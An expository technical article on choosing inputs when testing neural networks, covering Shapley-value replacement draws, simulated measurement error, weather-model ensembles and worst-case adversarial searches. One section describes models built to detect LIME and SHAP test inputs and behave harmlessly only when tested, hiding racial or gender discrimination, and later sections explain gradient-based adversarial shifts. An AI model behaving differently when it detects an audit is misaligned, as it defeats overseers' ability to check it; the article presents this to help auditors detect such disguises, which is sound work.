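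Other experiments on both sides come close to assuming their conclusions. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean. Marginal draws came closer to this value, but for a linear model it is exactly what marginal Shapley values are meant to calculate. Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and recorded how much each feature improved accuracy. Conditional Shapley values for a single model matched these gains, but a retrained model can make up for a missing feature by using correlated ones, and conditional draws allow the same substitution.

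### Models that hide what they use

A dishonest developer can exploit unrealistic tests. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate on real inputs but look harmless when tested. Each model includes a detector that guesses whether an input is real or comes from a test. If the input looks real, the model decides purely by a sensitive feature such as race. Otherwise, it uses an unrelated feature.

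To train the detector, they perturbed real records in the same way as LIME or SHAP and taught a standard classifier to tell the results from the originals. They tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanations, using one harmless feature:

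| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Removed from first place, LIME | Removed from first place, SHAP | Real decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (race) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities (racial composition) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants (gender) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise against LIME left every real decision unchanged. The disguise against SHAP changed some, because the detector sometimes misclassified real records as tests and the model applied the harmless rule to them. For a quarter of the communities, the disguised model no longer made the biased decision, so part of the change in its explanations reflected a real change in its behavior.

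The attack fails if the detector can't tell test inputs from real ones. When Slack and colleagues made the detector less accurate, race again ranked as the top feature in the explanations. Replacing features with zeros in SHAP made the attack more effective, presumably because the detector can easily recognise zeros.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out how much protection realistic replacements give. Take two networks, f and g, with d features, and let D be the largest difference between their outputs. For Shapley values, the distance between their explanations of the same input is at most

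2√d × D

D is the largest difference over all possible inputs when replacements are marginal draws or a constant, but over only realistic inputs when they are conditional draws. If a disguised model matches the biased one on every realistic input, D is zero for conditional draws, and both models get the same explanation. Marginal draws may give them different explanations, because the two models may differ greatly on unrealistic inputs.

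This guarantee is fragile, however, because a single realistic input on which the models disagree can make D large, and the disguises against SHAP changed many real decisions. Lin and colleagues also assume that the tester can sample exactly from the conditional distribution, which is rarely possible.

They found that conditional draws have a disadvantage when the input changes instead of the network. For two inputs x and x′, the distance between the explanations is at most

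2√d × K × (distance between x and x′)

With marginal draws, K is L, the network's steepest possible slope. With conditional draws it is L + 2BM, where B is a limit on the size of the output and M measures how quickly the conditional distribution shifts as the kept features change. For two standardised normal features with a positive correlation ρ, their formula for M becomes

M = ½ × √(2ρ / (1 − ρ²))

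M is about 1.5 for the boiler sensors and would be about 5 at a correlation of 0.99. If a network's output lies between 0 and 1, B is 1, so conditional draws add about 3 to K when M is 1.5 and about 10 when M is 5. A small change in one reading could therefore change the explanation a lot. These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues say they are often far above the changes seen in practice.

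### A compromise, and what has happened since

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal draws suit questions about a particular model and conditional draws suit questions about the data, so neither is better in general.

For the first, they trained a model on loan data to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten with their averages, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear on the scale they measured, and a feature's marginal Shapley value is then the change from setting it to its average. But they are right that a rejected applicant gains nothing from changing a feature the model doesn't use.

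The second example used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then tried to recover those 40. They used a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped.

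The elastic net, a different type of regression, spreads its weights over correlated genes. With this model, marginal draws did about as well as conditional draws had with the lasso. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

The two kinds of draw agree when features are independent, so testers can sometimes reduce the conflict by grouping correlated features. If the two boiler sensors count as one feature, its Shapley value is 2 with either kind of draw. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) recommends grouping features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, partly because conditional results become hard to estimate. In simulations with 500 records and two features correlated at 0.9,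 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance only 73% of the time for one feature and 68% for the other, and larger samples did not fix this.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) combines the two approaches. Its method changes features independently but counts only the results that fall in a realistic region. This protects the Shapley values from odd model outputs outside that region, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of unused features. Suppose the realistic region for the boiler contains all pairs of readings that differ by at most 1. When the tester keeps the second reading at 2, only first readings between 1 and 3 count, and these average about 1.5. The Shapley values are then about 1.24 and 0.76, so the unused sensor still gets credit.

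The dispute was still open in 2026. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) wrote in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the marginal version had become dominant in recent work and that the most popular software uses it. In the same month, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) described the conditional version as the standard one. Gnasso calls the choice "not a settled matter" and holds that the two versions measure different things. In one of Gnasso's simulations, a feature the model did not use had a correlation of 0.8 with one it did. The conditional method found the unused feature significant in all 60 simulated datasets, and the marginal method found it significant in 5% of them.

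The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. No version made their decisions reliably more accurate than having no explanation. Conditional draws raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while marginal draws had no clear effect on confidence. The study covered only tables of financial, health and similar data, but it suggests that realistic explanations can make people more confident without improving their decisions.

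### Choosing by purpose

The boiler network shows why the purpose has to come first. The second sensor is irrelevant to the calculation, informative about the temperature, and no help to this network if the first sensor breaks. The following rule extends the compromise of Chen and colleagues to four common purposes:

| Purpose | What to put in | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which inputs the network reads | Marginal draws, or any change to one feature alone | The effect may never occur in use, or the model may be hiding it |
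| Predict behaviour in normal use | Conditional draws or real records | Correlated features can each look unimportant |
| Prepare for faults or changed conditions | The values that the fault or new conditions would produce | The tester may imagine the wrong fault |
| Learn about the world | Conditional draws | Correlation may look like causation |

Even an unrealistic input can show that a network uses a feature, if changing only that feature changes the output. But the feature may affect the output only for inputs that never occur, as with the extra term in the earlier sensor example, which responds only to readings below 60.

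Finding no effect is weaker evidence, since the tester may have missed the inputs where the feature matters or the developer may have disguised the model. An auditor who suspects a disguise should include realistic tests, such as changing only the race in a real record. The changed record often still looks real, in which case a model like those Slack and colleagues built would apply its biased rule. An auditor looking for discrimination should also compare the model's actual decisions for different groups, because a model can ignore a sensitive column and still discriminate through the others.

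To measure how a network behaves in normal use, the tester should use perturbed inputs that resemble those the network will receive. If an operator wants to know how the output responds when the boiler cools, the tester should lower both readings together. Testing each sensor separately with conditional draws would show a small effect for the first and none for the second, and the operator might wrongly conclude that neither reading matters much.

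Shapley values are a poor guide to the effect of a specific change, however the tester draws replacement values. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the current output minus the average output, whether the output is rising or falling at that point. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, that for sufficiently flexible models such as neural networks, methods like SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature will raise the output. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on the changes of interest.

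A good test of a fault is often unrealistic by the standards of the training data. If one of a boiler's two temperature sensors fails, their readings will no longer match, and the engineer needs to know what the network does then. The tester should therefore change one reading and leave the other alone. This test relies on Janzing and colleagues' distinction between an object and the numbers a program receives, since the boiler's temperature stays the same while one of the numbers is wrong.

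The replacement value should match the fault being tested. A sensor that froze long ago gives a typical reading unrelated to the current temperature, so a marginal draw simulates it. A sensor that loses power may send zeros, and the tester should insert the zero before standardisation, because a zero inserted afterwards would mean an average temperature. For a sensor that drifts, the tester should add an error that grows gradually. Any extrapolation by the network is part of the result, because the network would also extrapolate in a real failure. Conditional draws would hide the danger by replacing the broken sensor's reading with one that fits the working sensor's.

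Changed conditions usually affect several features at once. If a clinic starts to treat younger patients, their number of pregnancies, blood pressure and other features will differ too. Changing age alone would produce records that are unrealistic for the clinic both before and after the shift. The tester needs records from the new setting, or a reasonable model of it.

**Learning about the world.** Scientists often train a network to study the data, and they may not care much which of several correlated features it uses. Conditional draws suit this purpose because they assign importance to any feature that carries information about the output. Frye and colleagues show that if the network's predictions match the true probabilities, the results describe how well the features predict the real outcome. If the network predicts poorly, the results also reflect its errors.

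Even then, a feature that predicts an outcome may not cause it. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, note that changing one feature in the real world may change others. Their method uses knowledge of these causal links to divide a feature's total effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. The scientist has to supply that knowledge, and Sarpong and Commey warn that studies rarely state the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation. In the boiler example, conditional draws correctly show that the second sensor carries information about the temperature, but warming that sensor by hand would not heat the boiler.

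## Sampling within measurement error

A sensor may fail once in several years, but even a working instrument gives slightly different readings of the same thing. If a laboratory tested the first diabetes patient's blood again, the glucose reading might come out at 145 or 151 instead of 148. To find out whether such differences matter, a tester simulates many sets of readings that the instruments could have given and runs the network on each. The steps are:

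1. Build an error model, which states how far readings may differ from the true values and in what joint pattern.
2. Draw a random set of errors from the model and add them to the readings.
3. Recalculate any features that depend on the altered readings.
4. Prepare the new input exactly as in training and run the network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, often 1,000.
6. Report how widely the outputs spread and how often the decision changed.

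Pescatore, Milliken and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature*, applied much of this procedure to a blood test for early pancreatic cancer. The test combines the levels of five proteins into a score and compares it with a cutoff. They don't say whether a neural network computes the score, but the procedure uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way for any model.

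### Building the error model

An instrument's specification is the easiest source for the size of its measurement error, but the wording can be ambiguous. "±3%" may mean one standard deviation, a range that contains 95% of the errors, or a limit the manufacturer guarantees. If it is a 95% range for normally distributed errors, the standard deviation is only about 1.5%. A tester who draws errors with a standard deviation of 3% would make the network look roughly twice as unstable as it is.

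Repeat readings avoid this problem. Pescatore and colleagues divided serum into small portions, froze them and measured four portions a day for 20 days. For a medium level of the protein ICAM1, the standard deviation was 6.3% of the average reading within a day but 14.0% across days. Readings taken on the same day share that day's conditions, so a laboratory that repeated its readings on a single day would have underestimated the error by more than half.

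The error can also depend on the level being measured. At the lowest concentration of ICAM1 that the test can quantify, the standard deviation across days was 36.7%. *Utility of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I normalized to left ventricular mass* assumes that the error in troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is 20% below 2.5 nanograms per litre and 5% above it. The researchers had only one reading per participant, so they based the error sizes on the manufacturer's precision studies and the literature. They also considered larger errors (30% and 7.5%) and smaller ones (10% and 2.5%). Trying several error models is sensible whenever the tester has no repeat readings.

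Repeat readings can't reveal a bias, because an instrument that always reads 5% too high is consistent. Finding a bias takes a calibration study, which compares the instrument with a trusted reference. No validated reference method exists for four of the proteins in the cancer test, so Pescatore and colleagues compared their readings of 16 patient samples with another laboratory's. The average difference was at most 11.2% for each protein, but this doesn't show that either laboratory was right.

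A tester who knows the likely size of a bias, but not its direction, should draw one bias and apply it to every patient in a simulated run. A bias shifts all the readings the same way, so it doesn't partly cancel across patients as independent errors do. Pescatore and colleagues examined some biases separately from their random draws. Certain antibodies in a patient's blood can distort the reading of cathepsin D, another of the proteins, and the largest distortion the researchers saw was a 28.8% increase. Raising cathepsin D by that much in all 738 stored results turned nine of them from negative to positive. Leaving samples at room temperature for three days had a larger effect on cathepsin D, lowering one reading by 50%, but the company plans to reject samples that may have been warm for more than six hours.

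A yes-or-no feature needs a probability instead of a standard deviation. If a clinic finds that 3% of the patients it recorded as non-smokers do smoke, the tester changes a recorded non-smoker's value from 0 to 1 in 3% of the draws.

### Errors that move together

Suppose a network estimates how much heat a radiator gives off from the temperature of the water flowing in and the temperature of the water flowing out. The output rises by 0.5 for each extra degree at the inlet and falls by 0.5 for each extra degree at the outlet. Each thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 2 °C. For small errors, a first-order formula extends the earlier estimate of output spread to errors that are correlated:

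output variance ≈ gᵀΣg

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes, and Σ is the error covariance matrix. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each error. Every other entry holds the covariance of two errors, which is their correlation ρ multiplied by both standard deviations. For two features the formula becomes

output variance ≈ g₁²σ₁² + g₂²σ₂² + 2g₁g₂ρσ₁σ₂

With g = (0.5, −0.5) and both errors equal to 2, the results are:

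- **Independent errors:** 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the standard deviation of the output is 1.41.
- **Errors correlated at 0.9:** 2 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.2, so the standard deviation is 0.45.

Errors might be correlated this strongly if the same electronic unit reads both thermometers. To simulate them, the tester can add one shared error with a variance of 3.6 to both readings, then a separate error with a variance of 0.4 to each. The shared error cancels because the network responds to the difference between the temperatures. If the network responded to their sum, with both slopes at 0.5, the shared error would not cancel and the output's standard deviation would be 1.95.

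The correlation matters even more for decisions. Suppose the unperturbed output exceeds a cutoff by 1 and the errors are normally distributed. Then 24% of the draws fall below the cutoff if the errors are independent, but only 1.3% do if they are correlated. Perturbing one thermometer at a time would not reveal this difference, because each reading alone produces an output standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

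Correlated readings can have independent errors. The two boiler sensors in the earlier example agree closely because both follow the boiler's temperature, yet their errors may be independent. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, take the correlations for their noise from the data, so that perturbed records keep the usual relationships between features. This is reasonable for exploring the neighbourhood of a record, but it can badly misstate measurement error. In the radiator example, inlet and outlet temperatures have a correlation of 0.9. If their errors were independent, a tester who gave the errors that same correlation would report less than a third of the true spread.

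Small noise hardly distorts the data, and Prakash and colleagues also say that testers can therefore ignore correlation when the noise is small. But correlation still affects how much the output varies. In the radiator example, halving both errors halves both output spreads, so independent errors still produce about three times as much spread as correlated ones.

### Tracing errors back to the measurements

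Many network inputs are calculated from other measurements. The diabetes network takes body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A patient with an index of 33.6 might be 1.70 metres tall and weigh 97.1 kilograms. Reading the height one centimetre too high would lower the index by about 0.4, and reading the weight half a kilogram too high would raise it by about 0.2. The tester should therefore perturb weight and height, then recalculate the index. If weight is also an input to the network, the tester must use the same simulated weight for that input and for the index.

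Particle physicists face a more complicated version of this problem because an error in one measurement can affect several inputs. *Reducing the dependence of the neural network function to systematic uncertainties* (Wunsch, Jörger and colleagues, 2019) studies a network that uses 30 inputs to pick out collisions containing a Higgs boson. It assumes a 3% uncertainty in the momentum of a particle called the tau. Some of the other inputs, including an estimate of the mass of a pair of taus, depend on the same momentum.

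They counted some collisions more heavily and others less, so that the overall distribution of momentum looked as it would after a 3% shift. Each collision kept its original, consistent set of values, and the distributions of related inputs shifted too. But this method shows only how the distribution of outputs changes, so a tester who wants to know which decisions would change has to alter the readings. It also preserves every correlation in the data, including ones that the errors may not share. Wunsch and colleagues give the example of a calibration error in the calorimeter, a detector that measures energy. The error affects the estimate of missing momentum but should have much less effect on the tau's momentum, which comes mostly from particle tracks. They recommend altering the values directly in such cases.

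An error in a measurement can affect a network that doesn't receive that measurement as an input. In *Optimal statistical inference in the presence of systematic uncertainties* (Wunsch, Jörger and colleagues, 2020), a network received three variables, and a fourth that it didn't receive had a 10% uncertainty. The three inputs still shifted because they were related to the fourth variable. The error model should therefore start from what the instruments measure, even if the network receives something else.

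Some draws will produce impossible values, such as a negative concentration. When the error is a percentage of the reading, the tester can multiply by a random positive factor instead of adding noise, which keeps the result above zero. Prakash and colleagues move values outside the observed range back to its nearest end and round whole-number features. After rounding, a count changes only if the noise is at least 0.5, so they enlarge the noise for these features. For measurement error, it is better to estimate how often people record the count wrongly, since enlarging the noise would simulate mistakes that don't happen.

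### Running the draws and reporting the results

Before sampling any errors, the tester should run the network repeatedly on the unchanged input. The outputs should be identical, unless the network uses randomness by design. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, made this check on a weather-forecasting network and found no spread when the perturbation was zero. With less precise arithmetic, however, small perturbations produced noticeably more spread because rounding errors kept adding noise during the calculation. Without such checks, a tester might mistake hardware noise for sensitivity to the inputs.

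Prakash and colleagues measure the spread as the root mean square of the change in output, f(x + ε) − f(x), over all the draws for one record. They advise against measuring stability by comparing the perturbed outputs with the correct answers, because that mixes the effect of noise with the model's existing errors.

In the cancer study, Pescatore and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of protein levels for each of the 738 samples. For 695 samples (94.1%), every draw gave the original result. For 17 samples (2.3%), more than a fifth of the draws gave the opposite result. The result never changed for 91.9% of positive samples, compared with 96.4% of negative ones. Nearly all the uncertainty was in samples with scores close to the cutoff. An average over all samples would have hidden these patients, whom a doctor might want to test again.

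If none of 1,000 draws changes a sample's result, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the draws can't establish the "100% certainty" that Pescatore and colleagues attribute to such samples. If 5% of the draws change the result, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

There are other reasons to treat the 94.1% with caution. All the researchers work for the company that makes the test. The samples came from the study in which the company developed it, so scores in new patients may lie closer to the cutoff. The researchers also don't mention any correlation between the errors, although one automated analyser measured four of the five proteins. Stable results can also be wrong, and in two validation studies the test missed more than a fifth of the early cancers.

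### When the formula is accurate enough

The first-order formula is much faster than sampling because gradients take little compute. If each input has an independent error with the same standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to σ² times the sum of the squared slopes. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, tested the formula on AlexNet, an early image classifier, using photographs of birds. They compared its prediction with the actual spread over ten noisy copies of each photograph. The two agreed well for small noise but less well for larger noise.

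Part of the disagreement may have come from the sampling, since a standard deviation estimated from ten draws is typically off by about a quarter. But the formula also assumes that the slope stays the same across the range of likely errors. Suppose a network returns max(0, x − 100), and the reading is 99 with an error of standard deviation 2. The slope at 99 is zero, so the formula predicts no spread in the output. But about 31% of the draws exceed 100, and the output has a standard deviation of 0.83.

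The formula can fail in the same way at the top of a peak, where the slope is zero but the output falls on both sides. It also doesn't give the shape of the output's distribution, which the tester needs to work out how often a decision changes. Sampling handles all these cases. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* notes that no single framework exists for calculating uncertainty in such applications, but suggests random sampling for carrying measurement error through a model, particularly a nonlinear one.

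A practical compromise is to screen many records with the formula, then check it by sampling perturbations for some of them. These should include records near the decision cutoff and some that the formula rates as stable. The network's own confidence is a poor guide to which records need checking. In Rodner and colleagues' study, the photographs whose scores changed most after noise was added were ones that AlexNet had initially classified with high confidence.

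### Adding noise to a reading that already has noise

A reading already contains measurement error, so adding more makes the data more spread out than the training data. Suppose the true values of some quantity have a variance of 9 across patients, and the instrument adds an independent error with a variance of 1. The network is then trained on readings with a variance of 10. If the tester adds another such error to every reading, the variance rises to 11.

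Adding noise is also unrealistic for extreme readings. An unusually high reading is probably high partly because of a positive error, so a second reading of the same patient would tend to be lower. Added noise is as likely to raise the reading as to lower it.

The tester can avoid both problems by simulating a second reading. Suppose the average reading is 100 and the patient's reading is 106:

1. Shrink the reading towards the average by a factor of 9/10 = 0.9. This gives 100 + 0.9 × 6 = 105.4, the best estimate of the patient's true value.
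2. Add a random amount with a variance of 9 × 1/10 = 0.9, because the true value is still uncertain. This is called the posterior variance.
3. Add a fresh measurement error with a variance of 1.

The simulated second readings for this patient have a mean of 105.4 and a standard deviation of √1.9, or about 1.38. Across all patients, their variance is 0.9² × 10 + 0.9 + 1 = 10, the same as in the original readings. Stopping after step 2 gives plausible true values instead, with a variance of 9 across all patients.

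Adding noise to an existing reading can make decisions appear to change less often than they would between two real readings. Two real readings of the same patient contain separate errors, so their difference has twice the variance of a single error. If the tester adds noise to one reading, the difference between the original and perturbed readings has the variance of only one error. Pescatore and colleagues shifted the measured protein levels directly, so their results probably understate how often a second measurement of the same sample would change the diagnosis.

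With several features, the same construction uses matrices. Let μ be the average record, S the covariance of the readings and Σ the covariance of the errors. The covariance of the true values is then T = S − Σ. The tester draws the second reading from a normal distribution with

mean = μ + TS⁻¹(x − μ)

covariance = T − TS⁻¹T + Σ

If subtracting Σ from S leaves a negative variance for any feature or weighted sum of features, the error model doesn't fit the data, because errors that are independent of the true values can't vary more than the readings that contain them. The method also assumes that the true values and errors are roughly normal, and that the size of the error doesn't depend on the true value. The average must also come from the right group, because a patient at a specialist clinic may resemble the clinic's other patients more than the general population.

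When error accounts for only 1% of the variance in the readings, the shrinkage factor is 0.99 and simply adding noise barely widens the distribution. The correction matters most for imprecise readings, such as very low troponin levels. The troponin study uses a related approach, in which the statistical model estimates each participant's true level along with the other unknowns.

### Weather forecasts from slightly different starts

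Weather forecasters run the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. They call the set of forecasts an ensemble. Some methods for choosing the starting conditions come close to fully modeling the errors in them.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, used starting conditions from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre repeatedly perturbs its observations and the model that supplies a first guess, and estimates the state of the atmosphere again each time. An error in one observation affects all the estimates that depend on it, so the errors have a realistic joint pattern.

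Selz and Craig took five of these estimates and shrank the perturbations to 0.1% of their original size. They were testing for the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences grow rapidly around storm clouds and spread until they limit forecasts to about two weeks. A conventional model based on physical equations showed this effect, but none of the six AI models they tested reproduced it in a physically consistent way. In some, the differences barely grew at first. In others, numerical noise alone made them grow quickly, and some of those models gave different results when the same calculation ran on a different type of processor.

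Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They tested four versions of the AI weather model Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead and are run repeatedly to forecast further. They started 16 forecasts from each of 24 dates. In the 24-hour version, small differences grew slowly and forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, differences grew much faster, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that growth near the poles came from instability in the model.

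A sensitivity test therefore measures how the network responds to an error, which may differ from how the atmosphere responds. The weather may still be hard to predict even if an AI model's forecasts stay close together. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI and physical models behaved similarly when the starting differences were large, so the mismatch is smaller for errors of realistic size.

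Other weather studies choose the size of the noise to get useful forecasts. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, ran three AI models from 50 starting conditions with each of four perturbation methods. They tuned the strength of each method, settling on 35% of each variable's normal variation for one of them. After one day, the choice of method accounted for 30–50% of the differences in spread for temperature, wind and rain, but less than 10% of the differences in accuracy. A forecaster may therefore get similar accuracy from simple and elaborate methods, but someone measuring sensitivity has to choose more carefully because the spread is what they are measuring.

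Very large noise can produce a different kind of response, so increasing the noise to make an effect easier to see can change the effect. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) added noise of up to 50% to the starting conditions of an AI model. With noise of up to 5%, the spread of errors in air pressure grew as the forecast progressed. With noise of 20–50%, it shrank, perhaps because the network pulled the strange starting state back towards ordinary weather. But when the researchers started the network from random numbers, the forecast still contained impossible negative humidity values after 84 hours.

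### Noise scaled to the data

General robustness tests often set the noise to a fraction of each feature's standard deviation across the dataset. This requires no information about the instruments, but a feature's spread is a poor guide to its measurement error. For example, a clinic usually knows its patients' ages exactly, even though they vary widely.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, applied such noise to networks trained on five datasets. They increased it from zero to one standard deviation in steps of 0.01, drew many samples at each level, and recorded a limit that the prediction error stayed below in 95% of them. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and used its shape to calculate a robustness index, where 1 is the most robust:

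| Dataset | Noise at which the error limit reached twice the original error (in standard deviations) | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | More than 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The two columns nearly contradict each other. The network for cancer deaths has the best index, although it took the least noise to double its error. The index depends only on when and how steeply each curve rises, not on its height. In the fitted curves, the error eventually levels off at about 242 times its original value for cancer deaths and about twice its original value for heart disease. The first column is more useful for judging how much harm noise does, though it favours networks with large errors to begin with.

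Neither column describes measurement error. The only input for cancer deaths is the calendar year, from 1990 to 2020, so noise of 0.05 standard deviations shifts the date by about half a year, which isn't a realistic recording error. In the breast cancer data, the features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, and adding independent noise to each makes them inconsistent. A real measurement error would usually change all three together. These tests can still be used to compare networks trained on the same data, but they don't show whether a network is stable enough to use with a particular instrument.

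### Stability and reliance

Sampling within measurement error can make an essential feature look unimportant. Miao and Matveev found that age was one of the three most influential inputs to the diabetes network, but a clinic that knows a patient's date of birth has almost no error in age. The draws would barely change age, so it would contribute almost nothing to the spread. A less influential feature with a large error could contribute much more. Ranking features by their contribution to the spread is useful for deciding which instrument to improve, but it doesn't show which features the network relies on.

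A feature with a large measurement error can still have little effect on the spread if the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1, as in the earlier sigmoid example. The tester has to remove the feature to measure how much such a prediction depends on it.

Random draws are also a poor way to find rare failures. A combination of small errors might reverse a decision even if none of 1,000 draws includes it, so ruling this out requires a search for the worst case. If the error model leaves out a link between features, the draws can contain implausible records, which the tester should check for separately.

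The result also depends heavily on the assumed size of the errors. In the radiator example with independent errors, 8% of the draws cross the cutoff when each thermometer has an error of 1 °C, 24% when the error is 2 °C, and 32% when it is 3 °C. The share of changed decisions is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states the size of each error, the correlations between the errors, and where these numbers came from.

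## Searching for the worst case within measurement error

Random draws can miss harmful combinations of small errors. To find them, a tester can use the network's slopes to decide which way to shift each reading. The error model stays the same, but the tester chooses the errors instead of drawing them at random. Researchers call the resulting inputs adversarial examples.

### How small errors add up

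Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of readings, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and reading i has an independent error with standard deviation σᵢ. By the earlier formula for output spread, the typical random shift in the score is

√Σ(wᵢσᵢ)²

Now suppose the tester may move each reading by up to one σᵢ. The largest increase comes from raising every reading with a positive weight and lowering every reading with a negative one:

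Σ|wᵢ|σᵢ

With 100 readings and |wᵢ|σᵢ = 0.1 for each, random errors typically shift the score by √(100 × 0.01) = 1, while moving every reading by one σ in the harmful direction shifts it by 100 × 0.1 = 10. If the score is 5 above a cutoff and the errors are normally distributed, only about one draw in 3.5 million falls below the cutoff, so 1,000 draws would almost certainly include no such case. Yet moving every reading by half its σ in the harmful direction lowers the score to the cutoff.

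For n equal terms the ratio is √n, and it is smaller if a few terms dominate. A linear score with eight inputs, the same number as the diabetes network, can't have a ratio above 2.8, so random draws come fairly close to the worst case. The gap becomes serious with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

The overall size of a shift doesn't reveal whether someone chose it. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a study of attacks on quantum classifiers, makes this point about shifts that are as long as typical random noise. In the example, moving all 100 readings by one σ gives a total length of √100 σ = 10σ, which is also the typical length of random errors. If the errors are normal and independent, the harmful combination is as likely as any other single combination of that length. Random draws miss it because harmless combinations are far more numerous.

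Correlated errors change the result, as in the radiator example. If a single calibration fault moves all 100 readings together and all the weights are positive, the typical shift is 10. A worst-case search is therefore most useful when the tester knows how large each error is but not how the errors move together. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, gave this as a reason to use such searches in particle physics. Physicists train networks on simulated collisions and usually check the simulation against real data one quantity at a time, so they rarely know how the errors move together across hundreds of inputs.

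Neural networks aren't linear, but over short distances they often behave almost as if they were. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to find harmful shifts in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

J is the loss, which is high when the network gives the wrong answer, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the inputs. Every input moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In one example, the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a different answer when each pixel moved by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

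Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, showed that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, a shift in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest harmful shift to change the classifier's answer, where d is the number of inputs. For one image classifier, this factor was about 400.

They also studied searches that can combine only m randomly chosen directions. Such a search needs a shift about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one, which is only 10 times as long when m is 1% of d. Measurements on four image classifiers were, on average, within 10% of the formula. An error pattern can therefore be mostly random and still allow a small, harmful shift.

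### MiniFool

The single-step method moves every input by the same amount, however precisely the instrument measures it. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, instead weigh each change against the measurement error. For each input x, their algorithm looks for the altered version x′ that minimises

(1/N) × Σ((x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/σᵢ)² + (f(x′) − g)²

The first term is the average squared change, in units of the measurement error. In the second term, f is the network's score for the class it originally chose, and g is a target, usually 0. If the errors are correlated, the tester can replace the sum in the first term with (x′ − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x′ − x), where Σ is the error covariance matrix.

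Leaving the input unchanged gives a loss of f(x)², which is at most 1 because the score is a probability. A change whose average square exceeds 1, the expected value for random errors, therefore cannot give a lower loss. If the algorithm changes the network's decision, the shift it uses is no larger overall than ordinary noise.

The tester then multiplies all the assumed errors by a number s, called the attack parameter, and repeats the search for different values of s. A decision is fragile if it flips at s = 1 or below, and robust if it flips only when s is far above 1.

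Flek and colleagues developed MiniFool for IceCube, a detector with 5,160 light sensors buried in the ice at the South Pole. In 2024 IceCube reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, which are hard to tell apart from other neutrinos, and expected about 0.5 background events among them. One of IceCube's networks distinguishes tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos using images of the light that the sensors record over time. Flek and colleagues assumed a 10% error in every pixel that had recorded light.

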